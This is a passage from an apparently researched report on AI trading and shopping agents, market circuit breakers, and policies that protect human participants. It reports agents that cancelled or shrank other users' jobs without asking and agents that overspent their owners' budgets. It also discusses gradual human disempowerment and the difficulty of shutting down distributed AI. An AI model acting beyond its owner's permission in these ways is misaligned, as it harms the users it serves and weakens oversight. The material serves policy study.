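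In the last step, people can no longer command resources or influence events. In the milder version they stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and in the extreme version they can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues associate the extreme version with financial markets that move too fast for people to take part. Markets have been that fast for well over a decade without harming savers, so speed seems a poor warning sign. A better one would be that people no longer own what the machines trade.

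### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply, also focuses on ownership. It argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies, AI could invest the profits for them, and governments could tax any money AIs earned for themselves. Since some people own far more than others, power would probably end up with a small elite, or with AIs that don't do what people want. The reply estimates that either outcome is about ten times as likely as one in which AIs do as they are told and everybody loses power anyway. It also argues that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

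If people live on shares, as some do now with index funds but on a much larger scale, their income is only as safe as their ownership. A worker who loses all their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights. AIs might also acquire property. In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors expects the assumption that AIs won't get strong rights to be the first to fail. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) extends the concern about enforcement to laws in general. As AI stops depending on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero, and laws that protect people then last only if somebody has a reason to enforce them.

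Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post, questions whether losing relative power is bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. The comparison works well for floor traders, whose privileges cost other investors money, but less well for humanity as a whole, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who also needed schools, hospitals and food.

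In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out people who notice and fight back. Evidence from markets supports this objection. Exchanges changed their rules after the crashes of 2010 and 2015, and Polymarket did the same after traders manipulated its bitcoin contracts. But each correction protected customers, whose money the exchanges still wanted. Nobody made a similar effort for the floor traders when exchanges stopped needing their labour.

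## Rules that slow, halt or bind the machines

Since the crash of May 2010, regulators and exchanges have written many rules to protect markets from fast machines. Some stop trading when a price moves too far. Others limit the orders a firm can send, remove the advantage of speed, or require firms to supply liquidity and test their programs. Nearly all of them rely on an exchange that receives every order and can refuse it. An AI agent that trades shares has to go through such an exchange, but one that shops, bargains or posts online usually doesn't.

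### Pausing a falling share

American exchanges set a lowest and a highest permitted price for each share under a rule called limit up-limit down, which Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes. With limits 5% either side of that average, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer falls to $38 and no buyer will pay it, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the offers at that price. If they don't, the company's main exchange halts trading in the share everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

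The 15 seconds allow a brief shortage of buyers to pass, and most of these episodes end in that time. Even after a full pause, prices tended to return to within the old limits, which suggests that many pauses were also caused by a shortage of buyers rather than by news. Stop-loss orders can no longer sell a $40 share for a cent within seconds, as some did in 2010.

It is less clear how much the rule improved on the simpler pauses that exchanges introduced in June 2010. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the rule permanent, cites an assessment by the exchanges that found fewer cancelled trades. Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction. The results may differ because Moise and Flaherty counted every cancelled trade, while the exchanges counted all of a share's cancelled trades in one day as one event. Pauses became rarer for large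 companies but more common for small ones.

On 24 August 2015, the rule that pauses trading itself slowed the recovery of prices. It paused 302 of the 1,569 American exchange-traded funds, according to *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016). *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of the day's pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. One exchange, NYSE Arca, also capped the price at which a fund could reopen, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Suppose a fund worth $40 reopens at $30. With a 5% limit (the actual limits were wider early that morning), it can rise only to $31.50 before the next pause. If each auction reopens it at the price where it stopped, the fund needs five more pauses, or at least 25 minutes, to get back to $40. Anyone who sells in the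 meantime gets a lower price because of the rule.

Exchanges have since changed the auctions so that the permitted price range widens step by step. No exchange may resume trading in a share until the share's main exchange has held the auction. By 2019, no comparable day had occurred to test these changes.

A separate rule halts the whole American share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. It wasn't triggered that day either, although the largest fund tracking the index fell by 7.8%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of an SEC research note, explains why. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and five minutes after the start of trading it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. These slow manual openings helped prevent the automatic halt, because the index still used Friday's closing prices for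 the other companies and so showed a fall of only 5.2%.

Halts may also speed up the fall they are supposed to stop. Someone who plans to sell next week may sell today if the market is down 6% and trading halts at 7%. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled this "magnet effect" for market-wide halts and found support for it in market data, with volatility and trading rising sharply as a halt came closer. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, and one took effect on the first day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

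Yet Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading instead slowed near the threshold. The results probably differ because losing access to the whole market can be expensive for a trader, while missing a few minutes in one share is only a nuisance. Short pauses in single shares therefore seem safer than market-wide halts.

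### Limits on what a firm can send

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it can move the price, whereas a pause takes effect after the price has moved. The American Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. EU rules require similar checks and a shut-off switch that can cancel all of a firm's waiting orders. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) describes the simplest check, which rejects any order above a maximum size, such as one in which a trader typed an extra zero.

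A limit on order size can't stop a faulty program from sending the same order repeatedly. If the limit is 1,000 shares and the program sends 50 orders of that size a second, it can trade three million shares in a minute without breaking the limit. Firms therefore also need caps on their total exposure and on how often a strategy may repeat.

A warning about a faulty trading program helps only if someone acts on it quickly enough to limit the losses. According to WatersTechnology's *Reg AT*, a software fault on 1 August 2012 cost the American trading firm Knight Capital over $400 million, and a competitor, Getco, bought the firm by December. According to meelod's *Useful Is Not Governable*, automated emails had identified an error and the router involved, but nobody treated them as alerts.

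ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes a soft block, which warns traders but lets them proceed, from a hard block, which traders cannot override, even by splitting the order. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, European supervisors checked how firms used such controls. Most firms had them, but ESMA calls their practices "not always robust". FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that American examiners still find brokers without order limits or capital thresholds. Enforcement therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the wording of the rules.

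These limits are meant to stop mistaken orders and orders from firms that can't pay. They wouldn't have stopped the fund company that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010, because it could pay and meant to sell. Shut-off switches can also make a crash worse, as they did that afternoon when many firms stopped trading at the same time.

### Taking the profit out of being first

Neither pauses nor limits end the race to snipe stale quotes. The remedy that Budish and colleagues proposed, frequent batch auctions, changes how the exchange matches orders. Take the earlier share that is suddenly worth $10.09 while somebody's offer to sell 100 shares at $10.00 is still standing. Three fast firms each want all 100:

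| Firm | Order of arrival | Highest price it will pay | Continuous trading | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | $10.05 | Buys at $10.00 | Gets nothing |
| B | Second | $10.08 | Gets nothing | Buys at $10.06 to $10.08 |
| C | Third | $10.02 | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |

In the batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second and then picks one price at which buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers offer. At $10.05, firms A and B both still want the shares, so the price has to be higher. The seller gets at least six cents more per share than in continuous trading. Next time, firm A and the others will bid more, until the price approaches $10.09 and sniping earns almost nothing.

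Speed still helps when news arrives just before a batch closes. But if each batch lasts a tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals benefits only when the news falls within a window of that length, or one ten-thousandth of the batch. People can't react within a tenth of a second, so they still can't compete on speed. The auction does protect people who have left an offer standing, because the fast firms must outbid each other for it.

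Batch auctions delay trades, and no new price appears between auctions. Aldridge describes the total cost as U-shaped, since very short batches still allow some sniping and very long ones leave prices out of date. The best measurements come from Taiwan. When its exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, overall market quality improved, although results for price accuracy were mixed. The switch to continuous trading in 2020 then helped smaller companies' shares but somewhat hurt slower traders.

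Both changes favour shorter waits, but even five seconds is 50 times as long as a tenth of a second. Europe's periodic auctions don't test the proposal either, because they mostly copy their prices from the continuous market. The estimated 17% saving in the cost of liquidity from ending the races therefore remains untested.

The American exchange IEX chose a speed bump instead, delaying all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. The delay mainly helps customers who let the exchange's own computer adjust their prices, because the computer can do so while the snipers' orders are still waiting. It doesn't change who wins a race between an order and a cancellation, because both are delayed equally.

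### Duties to stay and duties to test

After the 2010 crash, many firms and exchanges supported stricter duties for market makers, according to WatersTechnology's *Flash Flood*. The EU's main trading law, MiFID II, requires firms that use algorithms to make markets to sign an agreement with the exchange and post offers for a set part of the day. But it excuses them in exceptional circumstances, which is when people most need those offers.

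Nobody seems to have measured whether firms with such duties stay longer in a crash than firms without them. In the first minutes of 24 August 2015, the offers near the best price shrank by more than 70% for the largest companies and by more than 90% for exchange-traded funds. New York's designated market makers evidently didn't prevent the shortage. But the figures cover all firms together, so those with duties may have stayed while the others left. If a duty had no exemption, firms would want wider spreads on ordinary days, or privileges like those in the closing auction, to cover their losses in a crash.

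EU firms must test a trading algorithm before they use it and after every material change, and their systems must cope with twice the busiest volume of the past six months. They must also mark the orders that algorithms generate and identify the algorithm, which lets supervisors trace harmful trading to a particular program. A firm remains responsible for an algorithm it buys from someone else. Neither MiFID II nor its technical standard on algorithmic trading mentions AI, but ESMA lists retraining a model among the changes after which a firm should consider a new test. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one.

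Regulators would have to test algorithms in groups. Testing them one at a time would miss the collusion in Goldstein's simulations, which arose only because the algorithms learned from each other.

### Safeguards for agents that trade

Existing exchange rules may be too slow for crowds of AI agents, judging by a simulation from Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They first gave three language models 300 shares and a fake headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. Two of the models sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Wang and Saxena then put 400 agents that traded like one of these models into a simulated market, alongside traders who buy whenever the price is below the share's true value. The average deepest fall in price, with agents based on the model from DeepSeek, was:

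| | Fake headline | Moderate sale by others | Crash started by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause (limit up-limit down) | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents wait for a second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

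With 200 or 400 agents, the fake headline never started an exchange pause in 300 runs. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, so the sales were spread over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. If a price drops evenly from $100 to $92 in that time, the average is still $96.80 and the lower limit $91.96, so trading continues. (The real rule might act a little sooner, because it updates its reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%.)

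What an agent does at its loss limit matters even more. In the runs shown in the table, agents stopped trading at the limit. When they sold instead, as a stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed other agents to their own limits.

The freeze worked best, but it also had false alarms. In calm periods, it stopped the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times an hour. Waiting for a second source helps only against false news, and only if that source hasn't copied the first.

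The simulation probably exaggerates the danger by running all the agents on the same schedule. When each agent ran on its own schedule of between one and ten minutes, the share of headline runs that crashed fell from 100% to 13%, though with 600 agents it rose back to 97%. The simulation probably also understates the danger, because its bargain hunters never leave, whereas in 2010 too few buyers came.

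Ordinary broker limits wouldn't prevent such a crash, since a customer who sells 300 shares they own breaks no limit on size or credit. The danger comes from many customers selling at the same time. If a broker froze only its own customers' agents, those customers would be left holding their shares while other brokers' agents sold, so brokers might not introduce a freeze unless a rule requires all of them to do so.

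Wang and Saxena also examined the public code of seven research systems and found no loss or position limits outside the language model. One system, QuantAgent, lacked the stop-loss and the risk-checking agent that its paper describes. The seven systems are prototypes that can't send orders to a broker, and commercial products may be better. Still, the mismatch between QuantAgent's code and its paper is a good reason to test a trading program rather than rely on its description.

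Regulators have so far issued more warnings than rules about AI trading agents. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and in June Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding by trading agents. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

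### Where there is no exchange

When agents buy furniture or haggle over cars, there is no shared price whose fall could trigger a pause. Nobody can stop all such agents at once either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that even a single powerful AI system runs across many computers, so it has "no single plug to pull".

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that react to other signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in how often agents deal with each other, or one group of agents buying up a resource. The breakers would first raise fees or slow access for the fastest agents, and as a last step pause all non-essential activity. The proposal assumes a controlled agent economy whose operator has these powers. A large online marketplace could do this on its own site, but the open web has no such operator.

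Limits on each agent carry over better, because most purchases pass through a bank or payment company that can refuse them. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend, flagging unusual payments and cutting off agents in high-risk situations. The spending cap has to be enforced outside the model, because some of the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested overspent their owners' budgets.

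A cap can also help where agents post instead of paying. For example, the software volunteer can review 20 changes a week but receives one from each of 20 people and 180 from agents. If the agents belong to ten owners and each owner may submit only one change a week, the total falls to 30, and the number of people who get a review rises from two to about 13. The cap fails if an owner can open 18 accounts, so it depends on knowing who owns each agent.

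Batching works wherever buyers compete for something scarce. A ticket seller could collect requests for a day and then hold a draw. Unlike a tenth of a second on an exchange, a day is long enough for people to take part. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) treats such rules as a safety measure, because harmful behaviour can arise from the combination of agents and market rules even if no single agent is at fault. Private bargaining is harder to batch, since each deal has its own terms. Market-making duties have no obvious equivalent in markets such as used furniture, where nobody is required to keep offering to buy.

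The ability to undo a trade is the hardest thing to reproduce. In 2010 the exchanges could cancel the worst trades because they had the records and the authority. A shop may accept a return, but nobody can recall a cryptocurrency payment without the recipient's help, or make a seller forget how much a buyer's agent said it could spend. Wang and Saxena recommend a second approval before trading agents place large or urgent orders, and the same check would suit other irreversible actions. But approval takes time, and a buyer who waits a day to approve a payment may lose a sofa to someone whose agent pays at once.

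## Measures that protect a place for people

Pauses, order limits and batch auctions act on machines. A regulator or marketplace can also try to protect people directly, by measuring how they fare, limiting what they can trade, making machines identify themselves, reserving some channels for people, or giving everyone an agent. Several of these measures can hurt the people they are meant to help.

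### Checking how people fare

SEBI, the Indian regulator, can compare individuals with trading firms because every investor has a tax number. Patankar and Rath used these numbers to link records from exchanges, brokers and share depositories, which also reveals patterns that no single broker could see. Over the two years to March 2026, 13% of individual traders owned less than ₹100,000 ($1,100) of shares and equity funds but traded more than ₹10 million ($111,000) of derivatives. This group accounted for 52% of the losses.

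A marketplace for AI agents could keep similar records and check four things: what people paid, how often they succeeded, how long they waited and whether they came back. Here are invented results for 1,000 people and 1,000 agents that tried to buy the same model of used laptop in the same week:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the laptop | 60% | 80% |
| Average price paid | $198 | $200 |
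| Typical wait for an answer | 9 hours | 2 minutes |
| Didn't return within three months | 30% | 10% |

In completed sales, people paid slightly less than agents did. But if everyone who failed to buy the laptop then bought it in a shop for $240, the average person would pay $214.80 and the average agent's owner $208. An audit of completed sales alone would miss this disadvantage to people.

A fair comparison also requires both groups to buy the same things. Forter reports that the average agent order was worth more than twice as much as the average direct purchase, so comparing all orders would mostly reflect what each group buys. Auditors could avoid this problem by adapting the method of Schwarz and colleagues, who sent identical orders through several brokers at the same time. The auditors would place identical orders at the same time, some by hand and others through an agent.

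As people become scarcer, auditors have to seek them out. If 5% of 2,000 buyers are people, that is only 100 people, and when their measured success rate is 60%, the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%.

### What happened when India restricted trading

In November 2024 SEBI, India's securities regulator, made some of the riskiest trades harder to place, partly to protect individuals. It let each exchange offer weekly contracts on only one index, raised the minimum contract size to ₹1.5 million (about $17,000), and required option sellers to deposit more money on a contract's last day. The government had raised the tax on derivatives trades in October.

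Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the number of people trading index options fell by 27%, and the number trading index futures fell by 29%. The numbers trading options and futures on single shares fell by only 9% and 10%. The tax applied to all four products, but SEBI had aimed its rules mainly at index contracts, so the difference suggests that the rules drove some people out. Patankar and Rath caution, however, that participation was already falling before November and that the timing doesn't establish a cause. People who like cheap last-day bets on an index might also give up sooner than other traders under any rules.

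About 4.6 million people who had traded in the year to March 2025 didn't trade at all in the following year. The equivalent figure a year earlier was 2.6 million. Individuals' total losses fell by 18%, but the average loss per trader rose slightly. (Patankar and Rath put the rise at 2%, although the two averages they print are 3.5% apart.)

The average loss can rise even if nobody loses more. Suppose five small traders lose $20 each and five large ones lose $200 each, an average of $110. If three of the small traders leave, the average rises to about $149, although nobody's loss has changed. The smallest traders in India left in larger numbers, so this may explain the rise. SEBI could find out by following the same people from year to year, which its linked records allow.

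The restrictions didn't reduce speculation for long. Daily turnover in index options fell by 17% at first, but by March 2026 it was 87% higher than in November 2024. Individuals still accounted for 38% of turnover in early 2026.

The 4.6 million people who left lost their place in this market, but most of them are probably better off, because about nine in ten individuals there were losing money. The same isn't true of someone who gives up on a clinic's booking system. The restrictions were also poorly targeted. A higher minimum size keeps out anyone with little money, including people who trade rarely and carefully, and pushes those who stay into bigger bets. A limit tied to what a person owns would have more directly reached the 13% of traders who had half of the losses.

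### Making machines identify themselves

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists four conditions for this duty to apply: the system must count as AI, it must be built for a genuine two-way exchange, it must communicate directly rather than through a human intermediary, and the other party must be a person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

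The European Commission approved detailed draft guidelines on 20 July. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the draft requires an agent to identify itself both to its owner and to outsiders it meets while working for the owner.

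The law requires an agent that haggles with a person over a sofa to disclose that it is an AI. This duty doesn't cover communication between machines, and it probably doesn't cover an agent that fills in a shop's ordinary order form, as most shopping agents do, because the agent and the shopkeeper never talk. Traders on an exchange don't talk to each other either, so the law doesn't require disclosure in much of the trade between people and machines.

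Godazgar and colleagues found that people tend to give worse terms to a bargainer labelled as AI. Agents' owners therefore also have a reason to evade the labelling rule, even though the label is a useful warning to the person on the other side.

Yet labelling machines also exposes people. If every agent announces itself, a seller's agent can infer that a buyer who doesn't is human, and charge them more. The disclosure rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers only what an agent reveals about itself, not how it uses what it learns about others. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, propose a rule that would help. Market makers' programs would adapt their prices to declared public signals, but not to "inferred human vulnerability". An audit of matched prices could catch violations, though the auditor would have to know which buyers were human.

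*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond a simple label and suggests a permanent digital identifier for each agent. A marketplace could attach signed certificates to the identifier, for example to confirm that the agent had completed 500 sales. Other marketplaces could check the signature, so the agent would have a reputation to lose.

But an identifier doesn't stop one owner from running a thousand agents. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human is behind an account. One existing system scans people's irises, and another relies on people who have already proved their identity to vouch for others.

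Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person is the one using it. It can give everyone exactly one entry in a ticket draw, even if agents submit the entries, but it can't keep agents out of a discussion forum, because an account's owner can lend the credential to an agent.

Identification also reduces privacy. A permanent identifier lets sellers link purchases across shops. The iris system keeps only a code calculated from the scan, but people still have to trust the device that scans them.

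Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing this drawback with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could prove that it can afford a $300 sofa without revealing that its budget is $500. Some of the agents tested by Zhu and colleagues gave away their budgets. Each proof can also look different, so that sellers can't link one purchase to the next. But the method protects only the information in the proof, so a buyer who takes six hours to reply still looks human.

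### Channels reserved for people

Some exchanges let individuals' orders trade ahead of others. On Cboe's EDGX exchange in the United States, an individual who sends no more than 390 orders a day on average can trade before a professional offering the same price.

This helps retail traders who post offers, because they no longer have to beat a program to the front of the queue. But it leaves market makers with fewer ordinary customers to cover their losses, as happens when wholesalers take away retail orders. In the earlier sniping example, nine investors per price jump kept the half-spread at 1 cent. If individuals' offers serve three of the nine, the market maker must recover its losses from the other six, so it charges about 1.4 cents. Anyone who sends a market order, including other individuals, may therefore pay more. The order limit also can't separate people from their AI agents, since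 an agent might trade only twice a week.

A seller can keep agents out altogether by requiring something they can't do, such as turning up in person. A theatre could sell 200 of its 1,000 seats only at its box office, then put any that remain online on the last day. This would benefit people who live nearby and have free time, but someone who uses an agent because they are too ill to travel would be worse off. Reserved channels can also harm everyone who can't use them, as the floor brokers' late access to New York's closing auction did.

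A marketplace can also reserve human review for people. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight for agent markets. Programs watch the market and flag suspicious deals, other programs freeze accounts or payments while they collect evidence, and human experts decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases. Programs would therefore decide which cases a human sees. If a program wrongly freezes a florist's account, the case may be too simple to reach an expert, but the florist could still lose a week's income.

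A right to human review on request would fix this, and it would get cheaper as people became scarcer. Suppose a marketplace freezes 1,000 accounts a day and each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing all of them would take about 31 employees working eight hours a day. If 5% of the accounts belong to people acting for themselves, two employees could review those. (Agents' owners would then have a reason to pose as direct participants.)

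### Whether giving everyone an agent helps

If people lose because they are slower than machines, an obvious remedy is to give them machines of their own. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues tested a simple version of this in the Melbourne experiment in which robots failed to prevent bubbles. In some sessions, participants could stop their robots at any time. In others, a robot ran until the end of the round once launched. A third set of sessions kept that rule and also penalized participants who didn't launch a robot soon enough.

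Access to robots couldn't make the group richer, because the dividends were the same with or without them and one trader's gain was another's loss. The money was divided about as unequally as in sessions with manual trading only. Participants who launched more robots earned more only if they also kept trading by hand. Asparouhova and colleagues suggest that people who know when to use a robot may simply be better traders.

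Robots also had drawbacks for the group. Spreads were wider in the first ten of the fifteen rounds. Only the sessions with a penalty for not using a robot had significantly more sudden crashes and surges than manual trading. There were just three such sessions, but the result is a reason to be wary of pushing people to use agents.

Agents have more to offer where a trade can benefit both sides, as long as they know what their owners want. Chen and colleagues describe Project Swap, an experiment by Hitzig and colleagues in which agents exchanged books for 201 people. Based on the participants' own rankings of the books, their average score after trading was 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable. Agents' imprecise understanding of their owners' preferences explained 85% of the shortfall, so these participants would have gained more from agents that asked better questions than from agents that bargained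 harder.

If some agents are better than others, as in Project Deal, market rules can affect how much that matters. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in which Claude agents bet on whether datasets would be released, while a separate program collected evidence for a fee. When the market paid only for new evidence, the owners of agents based on the stronger model earned 12.5 more per run than the owners of weaker ones. When it paid for every report, the gap shrank to 2.9. But in a larger set of simulations, paying for every report also led to many repetitive reports and nearly tripled the number of bets settled wrongly.

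Even agents of equal quality can get in each other's way. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who shared something scarce. Either each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other, or a single agent served everybody. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| What users shared | What the score measures | An agent each | One agent for all |
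|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of released changes, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

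Many separate agents did nothing in larger groups. In the budget task, 82% of the agents based on GPT-5.6-sol acted at some point in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of sixteen. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run, while agents based on Opus 5 never did.

In the group orders, agents often paid too early. The agent that paid had almost always received the special request from another agent, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't yet read the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with and without a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% succeeded with the rule and 46% without it.

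Clear procedures helped in the clinic too. The researchers told separate agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 agents' success rate rose to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

These results don't mean that everyone should share one agent. A buyer and a seller want opposite things, and whoever controls a shared agent decides whose requests come first. The scores measure the group's performance, so a user with unimportant work might have done better with a separate agent. But a marketplace that gives each person a separate agent will probably need common rules for how the agents deal with each other.

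### How separate the agents' economy should be

Agents could trade mostly with each other, in an economy partly closed off from the human one. Tomašev and colleagues use the word "permeability" for how much events in one economy affect the other. If agents buy and sell in ordinary markets with ordinary money, permeability is high, and a crash among agents directly affects people. They expect high permeability unless somebody plans otherwise. A completely sealed economy would be safe, but agents in it couldn't do useful things for people, such as booking holidays.

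A compromise would be a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for money. If owners can put in at most $50 a week, they can lose only what they have put in if there is a crash among agents. But the limit would also stop an agent from buying a car. Keeping the currency separate would be hard to enforce because it depends on what everybody does. If one shop refuses ordinary money from agents, the agents can go to another.

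A separate currency would also let everyone start with the same amount. Tomašev and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal means bidding for society's resources. The result is fair by Dworkin's standard if it passes the envy test, meaning nobody would rather have what someone else ended up with, including any leftover money.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for two holiday flats, one by the beach and one in town. Ana would pay up to 60 credits extra for the beach flat, and Ben up to 20. Ana gets the beach flat for 40 credits, and Ben gets the town flat for nothing. Ana wouldn't swap flats to get her 40 credits back, and Ben wouldn't pay 40 credits to swap, so neither envies the other. With ordinary money, a richer Ben might have taken the beach flat despite caring less about it.

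Equal credits don't make up for differences in agents' skill, though. Any price between 20 and 60 credits passes the envy test in this example, so a good agent might get Ana the beach flat for 21 credits and a poor one for 59. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that better agents may bid better, and that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other arrangement. Without it, a separate economy could push these people out, especially if the best flats were available only to agents.

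### Testing agents with real people

An agent marketplace can look good in tests only because the tests leave people out. Designers may also reject a rule because nobody in the test needed it. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, designing the market's functions together instead of separately raised its overall score by 79%, through a trading rule that helped only when slow traders were present. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to report who took part in a market along with the results.

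The slow traders were also simulated, as were the patients and diners in *Worse Together*. Simulated users don't get offended, lose interest or sleep. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials in real settings, such as a campus energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Researchers could give agents to some participants at random, let the others act for themselves, and publish the results for each group. They should also count the people who drop out.

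Chen and colleagues suggest a standard for judging the results, which is to choose the market rules that

maximise J, subject to U ≥ U₀ for every person.

J is the market's overall score, U is how well a person does under the new rules, and U₀ is a minimum for that person, such as how well they did before. Suppose a new rule gains 95 agents' owners $10 each and costs five people who act for themselves $20 each. The average participant gains $8.50, but the rule fails the standard. It would pass if the owners paid the five people $100 in total, and the owners would still be $850 better off overall.

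Taken literally, this standard would also have let specialists and brokers on the trading floor block electronic trading, or demand compensation, even though savers gained from it. A regulator would have to decide whether the minimum covers only what people get as customers or also what they earn from work that machines take over.
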